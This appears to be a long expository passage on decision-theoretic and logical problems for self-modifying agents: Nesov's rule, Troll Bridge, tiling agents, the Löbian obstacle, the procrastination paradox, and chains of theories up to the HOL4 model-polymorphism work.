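Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe". If T is sound, this step never takes effect. Suppose T proved A() ≠ a for some action, and let a be the first such action in the order. The agent would take a, so T would have proved something false. A sound T therefore cannot rule out any action, and step 2 cannot find two different payoffs for the same action, because together they would imply A() ≠ a. In Newcomb's problem, the agent finds the two natural proofs and no others, and it takes only the second box.

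Σ1-soundness is enough if there are finitely many actions and payoffs. The agent's action then depends only on which of finitely many sentences T proves, so we can write A() ≠ a as a combination of Σ1 sentences and their negations. Any such combination is equivalent to a Π2 sentence, and a Σ1-sound theory proves no false Π2 sentences.

Soares and Fallenstein achieve the same thing without a separate rule. Their agent checks payoffs from best to worst, an order Benson-Tilsen's result supports, and takes the first action that provably leads to the payoff it is checking. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best payoff, so the agent would take it unless another action with the same payoff came first. This protects the agent when it reasons about itself, but not when it reasons about other programs. Suppose a program always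 chooses Low, though High would give a payoff of 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. PA proves that the program does not choose Medium, and hence that choosing Medium would lead to 3. If the agent checks Medium before High, it names Medium as the best choice.

We can calculate what these agents do even though they use an oracle. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) translates them into provability logic, which studies how the symbol □ ("PA proves that") behaves. In its example, the payoff is 10 if the agent takes action a1 and 5 otherwise, and the agent takes a1 exactly when PA proves that a1 leads to 10. So A() = a1 is equivalent to □(A() = a1 → U() = 10), and U() = 10 is equivalent to A() = a1. Replacing U() = 10 with A() = a1 inside the first formula gives □(A() = a1 → A() = a1). PA does prove that A() = a1 → A() = a1, so the agent takes a1. An ordinary program can do such calculations when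 there are finitely many actions and payoffs.

Benson-Tilsen is not fully satisfied with the rule, because it makes the agent undermine its self-knowledge and it is unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule. The rule also blocks only proofs in T. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number just before choosing it and at no other time, so a brain scan would reveal the choice to an outsider.

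### What the agent's "what if" refers to

Suppose that T is PA, that PA proves some payoff for every action, and that b is an action the agent does not take. PA does not prove A() ≠ b, so by the completeness theorem PA has a model M in which the agent takes b. The agent does not take b in N, so M is nonstandard.

The agent takes b in M because of the algorithm's first step. Every real proof also exists in M, so if the first step had no effect there, the second step would find the same payoffs as in N, and the agent would make the same choice as in N. Instead, some infinite number in M codes a "proof" that the agent does not take b, and the agent therefore takes it.

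These models determine the agent's answer to "what would happen if I took b?" By the completeness theorem, PA proves A() = b → U() = u exactly when U returns u in every model of PA where the agent takes b. If the agent does not actually take b, all of those models are nonstandard.

The order of the actions affects which "proofs" the models contain. If b comes first, PA can show that a proof of A() ≠ b would lead to a contradiction, so M contains an infinite "proof" of 0 = 1. If b comes second, M contains an infinite "proof" of ¬Con(PA), but no "proof" of 0 = 1.

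The answers are still sensible if the payoff depends only on the action. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor in M also runs the agent and gets the same output, so it fills the boxes as it would for an ordinary program with that output. The output came from an infinite proof, but this doesn't affect the payoff because U never checks for one. Slepnev suggests that the agent's successes roughly match the problems people informally call fair, in which only the action determines the payoff, but admits he has no strong argument for this.

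If the payoff for b varies between these models, PA proves no payoff for it and the agent gives up. The problem is worse if U depends on the infinite proofs themselves, because the models in which the agent takes b can then all give b the same payoff, even though b would not produce that payoff in the real world.

### An agent that uses a consistent but unsound theory

The rule that protects an agent with a sound theory can harm one whose theory is consistent but unsound. For example, suppose an agent uses the theory T*, which is PA + ¬Con(PA), and tests action a1 before a2.

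1. T* proves ¬Con(T*), so it proves "T* proves every sentence", including "T* proves A() ≠ a1".
2. By the agent's code, that would make it take a1. So T* proves A() = a1.
3. T* therefore proves A() ≠ a2.
4. The real agent first asks the oracle whether T* proves A() ≠ a1. The answer is no, because T* proves A() = a1 and is consistent.
5. The agent then asks whether T* proves A() ≠ a2. The answer is yes, so it takes a2.

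The agent never compares payoffs. It takes the second action on its list, even if that action is disastrous. In Newcomb's problem, if it tests "second box alone" before "both boxes", it takes both and gets $1,000. If it tests them in the opposite order, it takes the second box alone and gets $1,000,000 by luck. Soares and Fallenstein's version would do hardly better with T*. It would take a1 if a1 led to the best possible payoff, and otherwise a2, even if a third action were better than both.

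T* proves that the agent takes a1, but the agent takes a2. An observer could see this mistake, unlike T*'s mistake about the shutdown button. The difference arises because the oracle answers no at once, where an ordinary proof search would run forever.

Readers of Slepnev's post worked out that, for a consistent T and two actions, the rule misfires exactly when T proves its own inconsistency. The argument just given for T* proves one direction. For the other, suppose T proves A() ≠ a2. T also proves that this proof exists, and hence that the agent takes a2 unless the rule applies to a1 first. T therefore proves that the rule applies to a1, that is, it proves "T proves A() ≠ a1". But T also proves that such a proof would make T inconsistent, so T proves its own inconsistency.

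An agent with more actions needs a theory that meets stronger conditions. For example, PA + "PA proves ¬Con(PA)" does not prove its own inconsistency, so the rule never misfires for an agent with two actions. But an agent with three actions would always take the third, because the theory proves, by much the same argument as before, that the rule applies to one of the first two, and therefore that the agent won't take the third.

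### Troll Bridge

Even with PA, which is sound, the infinite proofs can mislead an agent if the world responds to them. This came to light through a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant. He proposed, roughly, that if PA has a short proof of "φ implies ψ", and any proof of "φ implies not ψ" is much longer, then ψ is what would happen if φ were true. Eisenstat (2015) refuted this with a small agent and world in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a new version, which Eisenstat also refuted.

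*Troll Bridge* (Demski, 2019) presents Eisenstat's results as a story. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, defined here as crossing when PA is inconsistent. The payoff is −10 if the bridge blows up, 10 if the agent crosses safely, and 0 if it stays. The agent checks payoffs from best to worst, and checks crossing before staying.

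1. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. PA easily proves that staying leads to 0, so the agent's search never gets as far as −10. The agent can only have crossed because PA proves that crossing leads to 10, or that it leads to 0.
3. PA therefore proves two different payoffs for crossing, which means it proves that the agent does not cross.
4. It follows that PA proves "crossing leads to 10", since a false assumption implies anything. The agent crosses if PA proves this, and PA can verify that it does. So PA also proves that the agent crosses.
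5. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.

All this reasoning takes place within PA. PA therefore proves "if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, then crossing leads to −10." By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10. Since PA is consistent, it proves no better payoff for crossing, and the agent stays. (Demski's version skips step 4, which a reader supplied in the comments.)

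In every model of PA in which the agent crosses, the payoff is −10. The troll blows up the bridge only if PA is inconsistent, so each of these models contains an infinite "proof" of 0 = 1. Conversely, in any model with such a proof, every sentence has a "proof", including "crossing leads to 10", so the agent crosses. The agent thus judges the bridge entirely by models in which PA is "inconsistent". In reality PA is consistent, so a program whose only instruction was "cross" would get 10.

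### Whether the agent is wrong to refuse

One reader defended the refusal by arguing that an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea. The agent would then have proved that its own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do, so the bridge would blow up and the agent had better stay. Demski agrees that refusing is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove that. But the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up looks wrong, because it should be unsure.

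According to Eisenstat, the argument reasons backwards from effect to cause. It assumes that the agent crosses and infers that the proof search must have succeeded, though the search is what causes the crossing. In standard causal reasoning, we work out what an action would lead to by cutting its links to its causes and following only its effects. Nobody yet had a good way to do this for logical facts. Demski compares the case to a puzzle in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, so refusing to smoke because smoking is a sign of the lesion does nothing to prevent cancer.

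Another reader pointed out that the agent's inference would be correct for an observer. Anyone who knew the agent's code and saw it start to cross should conclude that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. This seems to be the best way to reconcile the two views. The theorem is true, and it is a good guide to what the agent's crossing would be evidence of. The agent is mistaken to use it as a guide to what crossing would cause, because the consistency of PA does not depend on what any agent does.

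The mistake is easier to see in an agent that can weigh risks. Demski considers one that assigns probability 0 to everything its logic refutes. It crosses if it gives crossing probability 0, which is a version of Nesov's rule. It stays if it gives staying probability 0. Otherwise it chooses the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if the two are equal. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the rule. Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing leads to −10, and suppose the agent crosses. Crossing cannot have had the higher expected payoff, so the agent must have crossed because of the rule, and the bridge blows up. By Löb's theorem, the agent is again certain that crossing leads to −10. Even if the payoff from an explosion were only −0.000001, the agent would stay and give up a likely gain of 10.

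Experience may not help either. Demski also considers an agent that learns its probabilities by logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that no one has yet proved or refuted. This agent may cross safely many times, getting 10 each time, and then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing. Demski states this result without proof. A simple trial-and-error learner that does no logical reasoning can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

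In the discussion of the post, Demski gave a chess example of the same circularity. A player could force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. But the player reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the rest, and so decides against the move. A reader objected that an unwise-looking move can be evidence of more mistakes to come. Demski conceded this for moves that the player already has another reason to distrust. The reasoning is circular only if the expected mistakes are the sole reason to think the move bad. Demski was willing to call the purely proof-based agent sane, but not the agent that weighs risks.

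Nesov's rule is hard to give up because without it, the much more common spurious proofs return. Later in the same discussion, Demski answered that an agent should learn from experience what its actions lead to, instead of deducing it. An agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges could then expect to cross this one safely, even if its logic proved that crossing leads to disaster. The drawback is that the agent's expectations about actions it does not take may contradict what it can prove. A reader worried that an agent willing to ignore a proof in this case might also ignore good evidence in others, and that a troll could count ignoring the proof as a dumb reason to cross. Demski replied that such a troll punishes any agent whose expectations depart from what is provable, and that any solution to Troll Bridge requires some such departure.

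## Chains of agents that each trust the next (2011–2013)

An agent that can rewrite its own code or build a successor has to judge an agent whose choices it cannot foresee. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, posed this problem in a talk at the 2011 Singularity Summit. *AI reflection problem* summarizes the task as building an AI that can prove things about its own proofs and modify itself on that basis, without losing the ability to keep doing so.

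Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formalized the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A tiling agent approves building successors with the same design and goal, so the pattern can repeat like tiles on a floor. One of the paper's solutions uses an infinite chain of theories that are all consistent but have only nonstandard models.

### What a parent has to prove

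Suppose an agent has a goal G and a theory T, and takes an action only if T proves that the action leads to G. One possible action is to build a successor that follows the same rule with a theory T′. The agent will build this successor only if T proves that doing so leads to G.

It could try to work out in advance everything the successor will do. But a successor is mainly worth building if it is faster or cleverer than its parent, and then the parent can't predict its choices. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require the parent to reason about all the successor's possible actions at once. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The natural argument is short:

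1. The successor's code shows that it takes an action b only if T′ proves "b leads to G".
2. If T′ proves "b leads to G", then b does lead to G.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does leads to G.

(The parent must also check that no harm results if the successor finds no proof and so does nothing.) Step 1 only requires reading a program. Step 2 is part of the soundness schema for T′, stated for all actions b at once.

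*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) includes the same step in a simpler model. The agent has a fixed fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion comes with a proof in T that its expected payoff is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent follows the suggestion if the proof is valid and otherwise takes the fallback. Anyone who believes that T's theorems are true can see that this agent does at least as well as the fallback. The agent should be able to approve a successor of the same design for the same reason, but it would first have to prove that the successor's theorems are true.

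### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the successor uses the same theory T as its parent. By Löb's theorem, T can prove step 2 for every action only if it already proves that every action leads to G or, in Fallenstein and Soares's model, that no action is worse than the fallback. A parent that could prove this would have no reason to inspect its successor. The parent therefore cannot use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself, a difficulty Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Löbian obstacle.

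Rewording the rule does not help. Suppose an action counts as "approved" if it is safe or if T proves that it is approved, and agents may take any approved action. T then proves "if T proves that this action is approved, then it is approved." By Löb's theorem, T proves that the action is approved, however dangerous it is. Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability, is provable for the same reason.

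Another idea is to accept an action if, for some number k, the statement "T proves that T proves that ... the action is safe" is true with "T proves that" repeated k times. If a successor finds a proof that such a k exists, the parent can conclude that T proves it exists. But the parent would again have to trust T to conclude that such a k actually exists.

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Fallenstein and Soares describe the simplest chain of such agents. Level 0 uses ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, and each higher level adds the soundness schema for the level below. An agent at level 7 can approve a successor at level 6, which can approve one at level 5, and so on. After seven handovers the chain reaches level 0, where the agent cannot use the same argument to approve another successor.

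Starting the chain at a higher level delays its end but doesn't prevent it. An agent whose theory combines all the finite levels can trust a successor that uses any one of them, but that successor's level then limits the number of later handovers. Logicians number the levels beyond the finite ones with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so a chain that starts at one of these levels also ends.

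Each handover also loses mathematical knowledge. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones in return. The player eventually wins with any strategy. PA proves this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. PA together with its own soundness schema does prove the general statement, because PA proves that it has a proof for each height. If an agent with the stronger theory built a successor that used only PA, the successor could not prove that the player always wins.

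### A chain with no last theory

The trust runs out because the levels decrease to 0. We can try to avoid this by making them increase instead. Let U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on be theories, where Uₙ consists of PA and, for each formula φ, the axiom "if Uₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ". None of these theories has axioms about its own soundness, and an agent that uses Uₙ can always hand over to one that uses Uₙ₊₁.

Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, presents a proof, mainly by Will Sawin, that this definition is legitimate. The proof is needed because the definition looks circular, since each theory refers to the next and there is no last one to start from. The diagonal lemma provides a sequence of theories that fits the definition, and Löb's theorem shows that any two such sequences have the same theorems.

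A sequence in which every theory proves every sentence fits the definition, because if Uₙ₊₁ proves every φ, then the axioms of Uₙ imply every φ. All sequences that fit the definition have the same theorems, so every Uₙ in the chain is inconsistent.

A more direct argument shows where the contradiction comes from. Let I be the sentence "every Uₙ is inconsistent", and suppose PA proves I. Then Uₙ, which contains PA, proves that Uₙ₊₁ proves 0 = 1, so by its own axioms Uₙ proves 0 = 1. PA can carry out this reasoning for all n at once, so it proves "if PA proves I, then I". PA then proves I by Löb's theorem, and I is true because PA is sound.

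### Trust with a condition

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired the chain by adding a condition. Their theory T–n consists of PA and, for each formula φ, the axiom

if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then (if T–(n+1) proves φ, then φ).

If φ contains a variable, the axiom covers all its values at once, as step 2 of the parent's argument requires.

If ZFC is consistent, as most mathematicians assume, then no ordinary number codes a contradiction in ZFC, and for each particular n, PA can prove by calculation that n doesn't code one. So T–n proves that its condition is met, and therefore proves "if T–(n+1) proves φ, then φ" for every φ. An agent that uses T–0 can approve a successor that uses T–1, which can approve one that uses T–2, and so on forever. All of them remain at least as strong as PA.

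The condition blocks the argument that made the first chain inconsistent. Suppose PA proved that every T–n is inconsistent. Each T–n would then prove 0 = 1, but the proof would need a calculation about n. PA can do this calculation for any particular n, but it cannot prove that the result is the same for every n, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent. PA therefore cannot complete the argument for all n, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

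This shows only that one route to a contradiction is closed. To show that there is no other, we can adapt a proof that Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, gives for a related chain:

1. Work in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest number n that codes a contradiction in ZFC.
2. PA can verify that n does so. The condition in the axioms of T–n therefore fails, and these axioms add nothing to PA. So T–n is sound.
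3. Because T–n is sound, the axioms of T–(n−1) are true, so that theory is sound too. The same reasoning leads back step by step to T–0.
4. ZFC therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T–0 is consistent", which is equivalent to "if T–0 is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
5. Now suppose that T–0 really is inconsistent. ZFC can check the proof of the contradiction, so by step 4 it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC is then inconsistent, contrary to our assumption.

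The other theories are consistent as well. If T–1 proved 0 = 1, then T–0 could verify the proof and, by its axioms about T–1, would prove 0 = 1 too. The same argument applies to each later theory in turn.

It also shows that T–0 proves everything the later theories prove. A reader of the workshop notes objected that the chain is therefore useless, since an agent could use T–0 for everything. But an agent that uses T–0 can approve a successor that uses T–1, and cannot approve one that also uses T–0. The successor's theory is still weaker, because T–0 proves that T–1 is consistent and T–1 cannot prove this itself. Unlike the finite levels, however, these theories can keep getting weaker forever without falling below PA.

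### A false theorem about set theory

T–0 is consistent, but it proves that ZFC is inconsistent. The proof reuses the argument that showed the first chain was inconsistent, with "ZFC is inconsistent" in place of 0 = 1. Let S be the sentence "for every n, T–n proves that ZFC is inconsistent".

1. Suppose PA proves S. Then T–n, which contains PA, proves that T–(n+1) proves that ZFC is inconsistent.
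2. If n does not code a contradiction in ZFC, the axioms of T–n imply that what T–(n+1) proves is true, so ZFC is inconsistent. If n does code one, ZFC is inconsistent anyway. Either way, T–n proves that ZFC is inconsistent.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning for all n at once, so it proves "if PA proves S, then S".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S. PA is sound, so every T–n, including T–0, proves that ZFC is inconsistent.

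T–0 thus has the same defect as T*, the theory PA + ¬Con(PA). In every model of T–0, the number that codes the contradiction is infinite. If ZFC were inconsistent, the theories in the chain would all be sound, because the chain of trust would then end at a finite number.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff point out the defect themselves. An agent that uses T–0 falsely believes that a search for a contradiction in ZFC will halt and that its line of successors will end. At the number that supposedly codes the contradiction, the agent's theory would be no stronger than PA, and its axioms would give it no reason to trust a successor. The line continues forever only because no such number exists.

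The harm this does depends on the goal. If G is "someone eventually presses the button", the agent could build a machine like the one in the shutdown example, which presses the button once it finds a contradiction in ZFC, and consider its work done.

A goal such as "the world is never destroyed" is much safer. If a machine can check whether the agent takes an action b, and whether the world still exists at any given time, then "if the agent does b, the world is never destroyed" is a Π1 sentence. T–0 is consistent, so it proves no false Π1 sentences. For such goals, every agent in the chain can rely on its own proofs and its successors' proofs, even though the theories have false axioms.

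### The button that every agent leaves to the next

Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that if each theory in an infinite sequence proves the soundness of the next, then all of them have only nonstandard models. Replacing the condition about ZFC with a better one therefore cannot make the theories in such a chain sound. Yudkowsky's note *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013) presents the theorem through a story about a button.

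Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with a single agent that wants someone to press a button but does not care when. At each moment, it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice a moment later. The agent reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have found a proof that someone will press it later still. Either way, it concludes, someone will press the button, so it waits. It is in the same position at every later moment, so it waits forever. Fallenstein and Soares compare it to a person who always plans to do some piece of work later.

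This agent trusts its own theory completely, so by Löb's theorem the theory is inconsistent. The same bad decision also occurs in a chain of consistent theories, so inconsistency isn't its only possible cause. Let S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on be theories that contain PA, and suppose that a single program can list the axioms of all of them and that each Sᵢ proves the soundness schema for Sᵢ₊₁. Each theory has one agent, which gets one chance to press the button. Agent i presses it unless Sᵢ proves "some agent after agent i presses the button". The diagonal lemma lets us define all the agents at once, although each one's rule refers to those that follow. As in the last section, we give them a halting oracle.

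1. We reason in Sᵢ about agent i + 1. If it presses the button, then some agent after agent i presses it.
2. If agent i + 1 does not press the button, then Sᵢ₊₁ proves that some agent after agent i + 1 does. Since Sᵢ proves the soundness of Sᵢ₊₁, we can conclude that this is true. So again, some agent after agent i presses the button.
3. Sᵢ therefore proves "some agent after agent i presses the button", and agent i does not press it.
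4. The same is true for every i, so nobody ever presses the button. Each Sᵢ has proved a sentence that is false in N, and N is therefore not a model of any of these theories.

The proof needs only an endless line of agents that trust their successors, and does not use Löb's theorem or Gödel's. If the line had a last agent with a consistent theory, that agent would press the button, because its theory could not prove that someone after it would. Some critics therefore doubt that the paradox matters for agents with a limited future.

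The theories are unsound and ω-inconsistent. For each ordinary number j, Sⱼ proves that a later agent will press the button. Every theory in the chain proves that this proof exists, and therefore that agent j does not press the button. So S₀ proves that some agent presses the button, but also that agent 1 does not, agent 2 does not, and so on. In any model of S₀, the agent that presses the button has an infinite index.

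The oracle affects the logical form of the false theorem. "Agent j presses the button" means that no number codes a certain proof in Sⱼ, which is a Π1 sentence, so "some agent presses the button" is Σ2. Real agents have no oracle and must eventually stop searching, so suppose each one presses the button unless it finds a proof within a time limit. A machine can then check whether any particular agent presses it, so "some agent presses the button" is only Σ1. If the limits are long enough for each agent to find the proof described above, nobody presses the button, and the theories prove a false claim of the simplest kind exposed to this failure, a claim that something eventually happens.

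The argument uses the soundness schema only for sentences of the form "some later agent presses the button". The theorem therefore does not rule out chains in which each theory proves the next one sound for a more limited class of sentences. Fallenstein calls it unfortunate that the theories of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff are unsound, and describes a chain of sound theories, developed with Paul Christiano, in which each theory proves the next one sound only for Π1 sentences.

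Agents that do not trust their successors press the button. If every agent in the line uses PA, a proof that some later agent presses the button would show that PA fails to prove at least one sentence. That would prove Con(PA), which PA cannot do. So no agent finds a reason to wait, and each one presses the button.

Fallenstein and Soares make the same point about ZFC. An agent that relies on ZFC cannot justify leaving the button to its successor, so it presses the button as its fallback action. They therefore see the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox, and warn that any way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. Replacing proofs with probabilities is not enough to avoid the paradox, because a system designed to use probabilities instead turned out to have almost the same problem.

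## Repairs to the trust chain and the limits logicians have proved (2013–2025)

If every theory in an endless chain proves the full soundness schema for the next, all of them prove something false, as the button story shows. MIRI's researchers therefore looked for weaker forms of trust that would still let an agent approve its successors. One repair limits trust to Π1 sentences, and another to an unspecified number of steps. Logicians had been studying such chains for other reasons since at least the 1980s, and their theorems show how much each theory can prove about the next.

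### A chain in which each theory proves the next consistent

The chain that Fallenstein described in December 2013 keeps the condition about ZFC from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's theories but replaces the soundness schema with a single consistency statement. The theory Cₙ consists of PA and the axiom

if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Cₙ₊₁ is consistent.

If ZFC is consistent, PA can check by calculation that any particular n meets the condition, so each Cₙ proves that Cₙ₊₁ is consistent.

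The earlier consistency proof works for these theories too. If ZFC were inconsistent, the condition would first fail at some n. Then Cₙ would amount to PA, Cₙ₋₁ to PA + Con(PA), Cₙ₋₂ to PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)), and so on back to C₀. ZFC proves that all of these are consistent, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

For Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's theories, the argument proved only consistency. Here it also proves soundness. The only axiom Cₙ adds to PA amounts to the claim that Cₙ₊₁ is consistent, which we have just shown, so all the axioms of Cₙ are true in N.

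Each theory also proves that the next is sound for Π1 sentences. Suppose Cₙ₊₁ proves that every number passes some mechanical check, but some number fails it. PA proves that this number fails, and Cₙ₊₁ contains PA, so Cₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. This argument can be formalized in Cₙ, which also proves that Cₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Cₙ proves that no number fails. The parent can therefore trust its successor's proofs about a goal like "the world is never destroyed", which is expressed by Π1 sentences.

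An agent that reasons in Cₙ cannot trust its successor's proofs that someone will eventually press a button, because these are proofs of Σ1 sentences and Cₙ does not prove that Cₙ₊₁ is Σ1-sound. If it did, it would also prove that PA is Σ1-sound, since Cₙ₊₁ contains PA. The extra axiom of Cₙ is Π1, so its negation is Σ1. If PA proved the negation, the negation would be true, which contradicts the axiom. Cₙ would therefore prove that PA does not refute the axiom, and so that Cₙ itself is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. An agent in this chain has no general reason to leave the button to its successor, so it presses the button itself.

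As in the earlier chain, each theory is weaker than the one before. However, from some point on, the theories all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, which measures roughly how far along the ordinals a theory can justify induction. This is because the ordinal never rises along the chain and can fall only finitely many times. Fallenstein conjectured that the theories all have the same ordinal as PA but had not had time to check.

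The chain does not need ZFC either. In a variant, the condition is that n does not code a contradiction in C₀ itself. If C₀ were inconsistent, it would be equivalent to PA with finitely many consistency statements added one after another. Every such theory is true and therefore consistent, so C₀ is consistent.

### Safety for an unknown number of steps

Parametric polymorphism, which its developers later renamed model polymorphism, lets parent and successor use the same theory. We add to the language of PA a constant κ, which stands for some natural number. The theory Tκ consists of PA, with induction also for formulas that mention κ, and an axiom for each formula φ:

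if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

If φ has other variables, the axiom covers all their values at once.

We can show by induction that these axioms are true for every ordinary value of κ. If κ is 0, the condition fails, so the axioms are true. Now suppose they are all true when κ is k. Then every theorem of Tκ is true when κ is k, so if Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(k) is true. The axioms state this when κ is k + 1, so they are true then too.

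Suppose an agent acts once per step, and takes an action only if Tκ proves that the action keeps the world safe for the next κ steps. It can approve a successor of the same design as follows:

1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ is greater than 0, the parent checks directly that building the successor does no harm in the first step.
3. The successor then acts only if Tκ proves that its action keeps the world safe for κ steps. By the axiom, the action really does so for κ − 1 steps.
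4. Together with the first step, this makes κ steps.

The successor can use the same argument to approve its own successor, and κ never decreases, because each agent counts the κ steps from its own time.

From outside the system, we can conclude that the world is safe forever, because the parent's theorem is true for every ordinary value of κ and therefore covers any number of steps. The agent cannot conclude this, because the axioms of Tκ mention κ and so Tκ cannot generalize from κ to every number. It cannot even prove that κ is greater than 0. If it could, the axiom for the sentence 0 = 1 would give it a proof of its own consistency. As far as the agent can prove, its successors' theorems may be worthless after κ steps. It builds them anyway because its goal does not cover what happens after that.

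According to *Vingean Reflection*, a page of open problems, this method and the consistency chain both escape the procrastination paradox. Under this method, if the goal is that someone presses the button now or within the next κ steps, the agent can't rule out that κ is 0. Only pressing the button now would meet the goal in that case, so the agent presses it. If the goal is that someone presses it eventually, the successor's proof helps only if κ is greater than 0, so again the agent has no reason to wait.

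The scheme requires us to state goals step by step, so a goal such as "finish this eventually, and choose a deadline later" does not fit. One attempt to extend the scheme let κ stand for an infinite ordinal, but the proof failed because the axiom refers to κ − 1, and some ordinals have no predecessor.

### The HOL4 implementation

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) carried out part of this plan in HOL4. HOL4 is a proof assistant, a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks them. Its logic is higher-order logic (HOL), in which "every" and "some" can range over functions and sets as well as numbers.

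Fallenstein and Kumar's work uses two copies of the logic HOL. HOL4 proves theorems in outer HOL, and inner HOL is a description of the same logic within outer HOL. Kumar and others had already proved in HOL4 that every theorem of inner HOL is true in all models of inner HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar added a model whose objects correspond to those of outer HOL. They also wrote about 1,800 lines of code that takes a formula φ and proves that it means the same in the model as in outer HOL. The result is a theorem of the form "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ". The code can produce such a theorem for almost any φ, even if φ is false.

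Because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, outer HOL needs an extra assumption to trust proofs in inner HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar assume a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an uncountable size so large that we cannot reach it from below by forming power sets or by combining fewer, smaller sets. Proofs in inner HOL may not use this assumption, so the principle works only once. To trust proofs that assume n such cardinals, outer HOL must assume n + 1.

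Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any versions that it permits, behave safely for t updates. The system installs v only if it receives a proof in inner HOL that, for every t, Safe(t, v) is true if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals. Fallenstein and Kumar's principle then gives, for every t, that Safe(t, v) is true if there are t + 1 such cardinals. Installing v takes one update, so the current system is safe for t + 1 updates if there are t + 1 such cardinals. This has the same form as the statement that had to be proved about v, so the argument can be repeated for the next version. The number t plays the role of κ.

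The remaining assumption is that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that a Mahlo cardinal, a stronger assumption that set theorists often study, would supply them. "The system never overwrites the file" is Π1, so a proof of it is reliable as long as the assumptions are consistent, even if these inaccessible cardinals don't exist.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that one purpose of the project was to identify the engineering difficulties. The most important difficulty that was not obvious from the theory came from HOL's type variables, which let a single theorem apply to many types of object. The model needs a type large enough to contain copies of all the others. If φ mentions that type, the code produces the impossible assumption that the type is smaller than itself.

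The next goal was to build an agent that used the method. *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) describes such an agent in Botworld, a grid world whose robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram each other. Like the agent in Fallenstein and Soares's model, it follows an untrusted program's suggestions only if their proofs are valid. Kumar and Fallenstein had formalized Botworld and designed the agent, but had only a partial proof that it worked correctly. They had to splice the suggesting program's code into the agent, because a verified way to run new code on demand was still a research problem. Each proof also needed a copy of Botworld and many other definitions inside inner HOL, and the software's running time grew faster than the number of definitions. Kumar estimated that the work would take another four person-years, on top of the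 more than 25 already spent on the tools the project relied on.

When Creighton interviewed Kumar for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (2019), the team had built much of the infrastructure but had not proved the theorem about several steps of self-modification. Kumar called this a massive undertaking. The failure to finish is stronger evidence that the method is impractical than that its logic is flawed, since most of the reported obstacles concern software.

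### What each theory can prove about the next

A closed circle of trust is impossible. If T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, T₁ proves the same of T₂, and so on back to T₀, then these proofs can be combined into a proof in T₀ of its own consistency. Gaifman asked whether a program could list an infinite chain instead. Łełyk and Walsh report that Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay answered yes. There is a computable chain of sound theories containing PA, each of which proves that the next is consistent. Fallenstein's chain is an example.

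The same theorem also shows that if a program can list a chain of consistent theories, PA cannot prove that every theory in the chain proves the next one consistent. If it could, the argument from Löb's theorem that showed every Uₙ in the last section to be inconsistent would apply to this chain as well. In Fallenstein's chain, PA can verify individually that C₀ proves C₁ consistent, that C₁ proves C₂ consistent, and so on. The chain avoids the inconsistency because PA cannot prove that every n meets the condition about ZFC.

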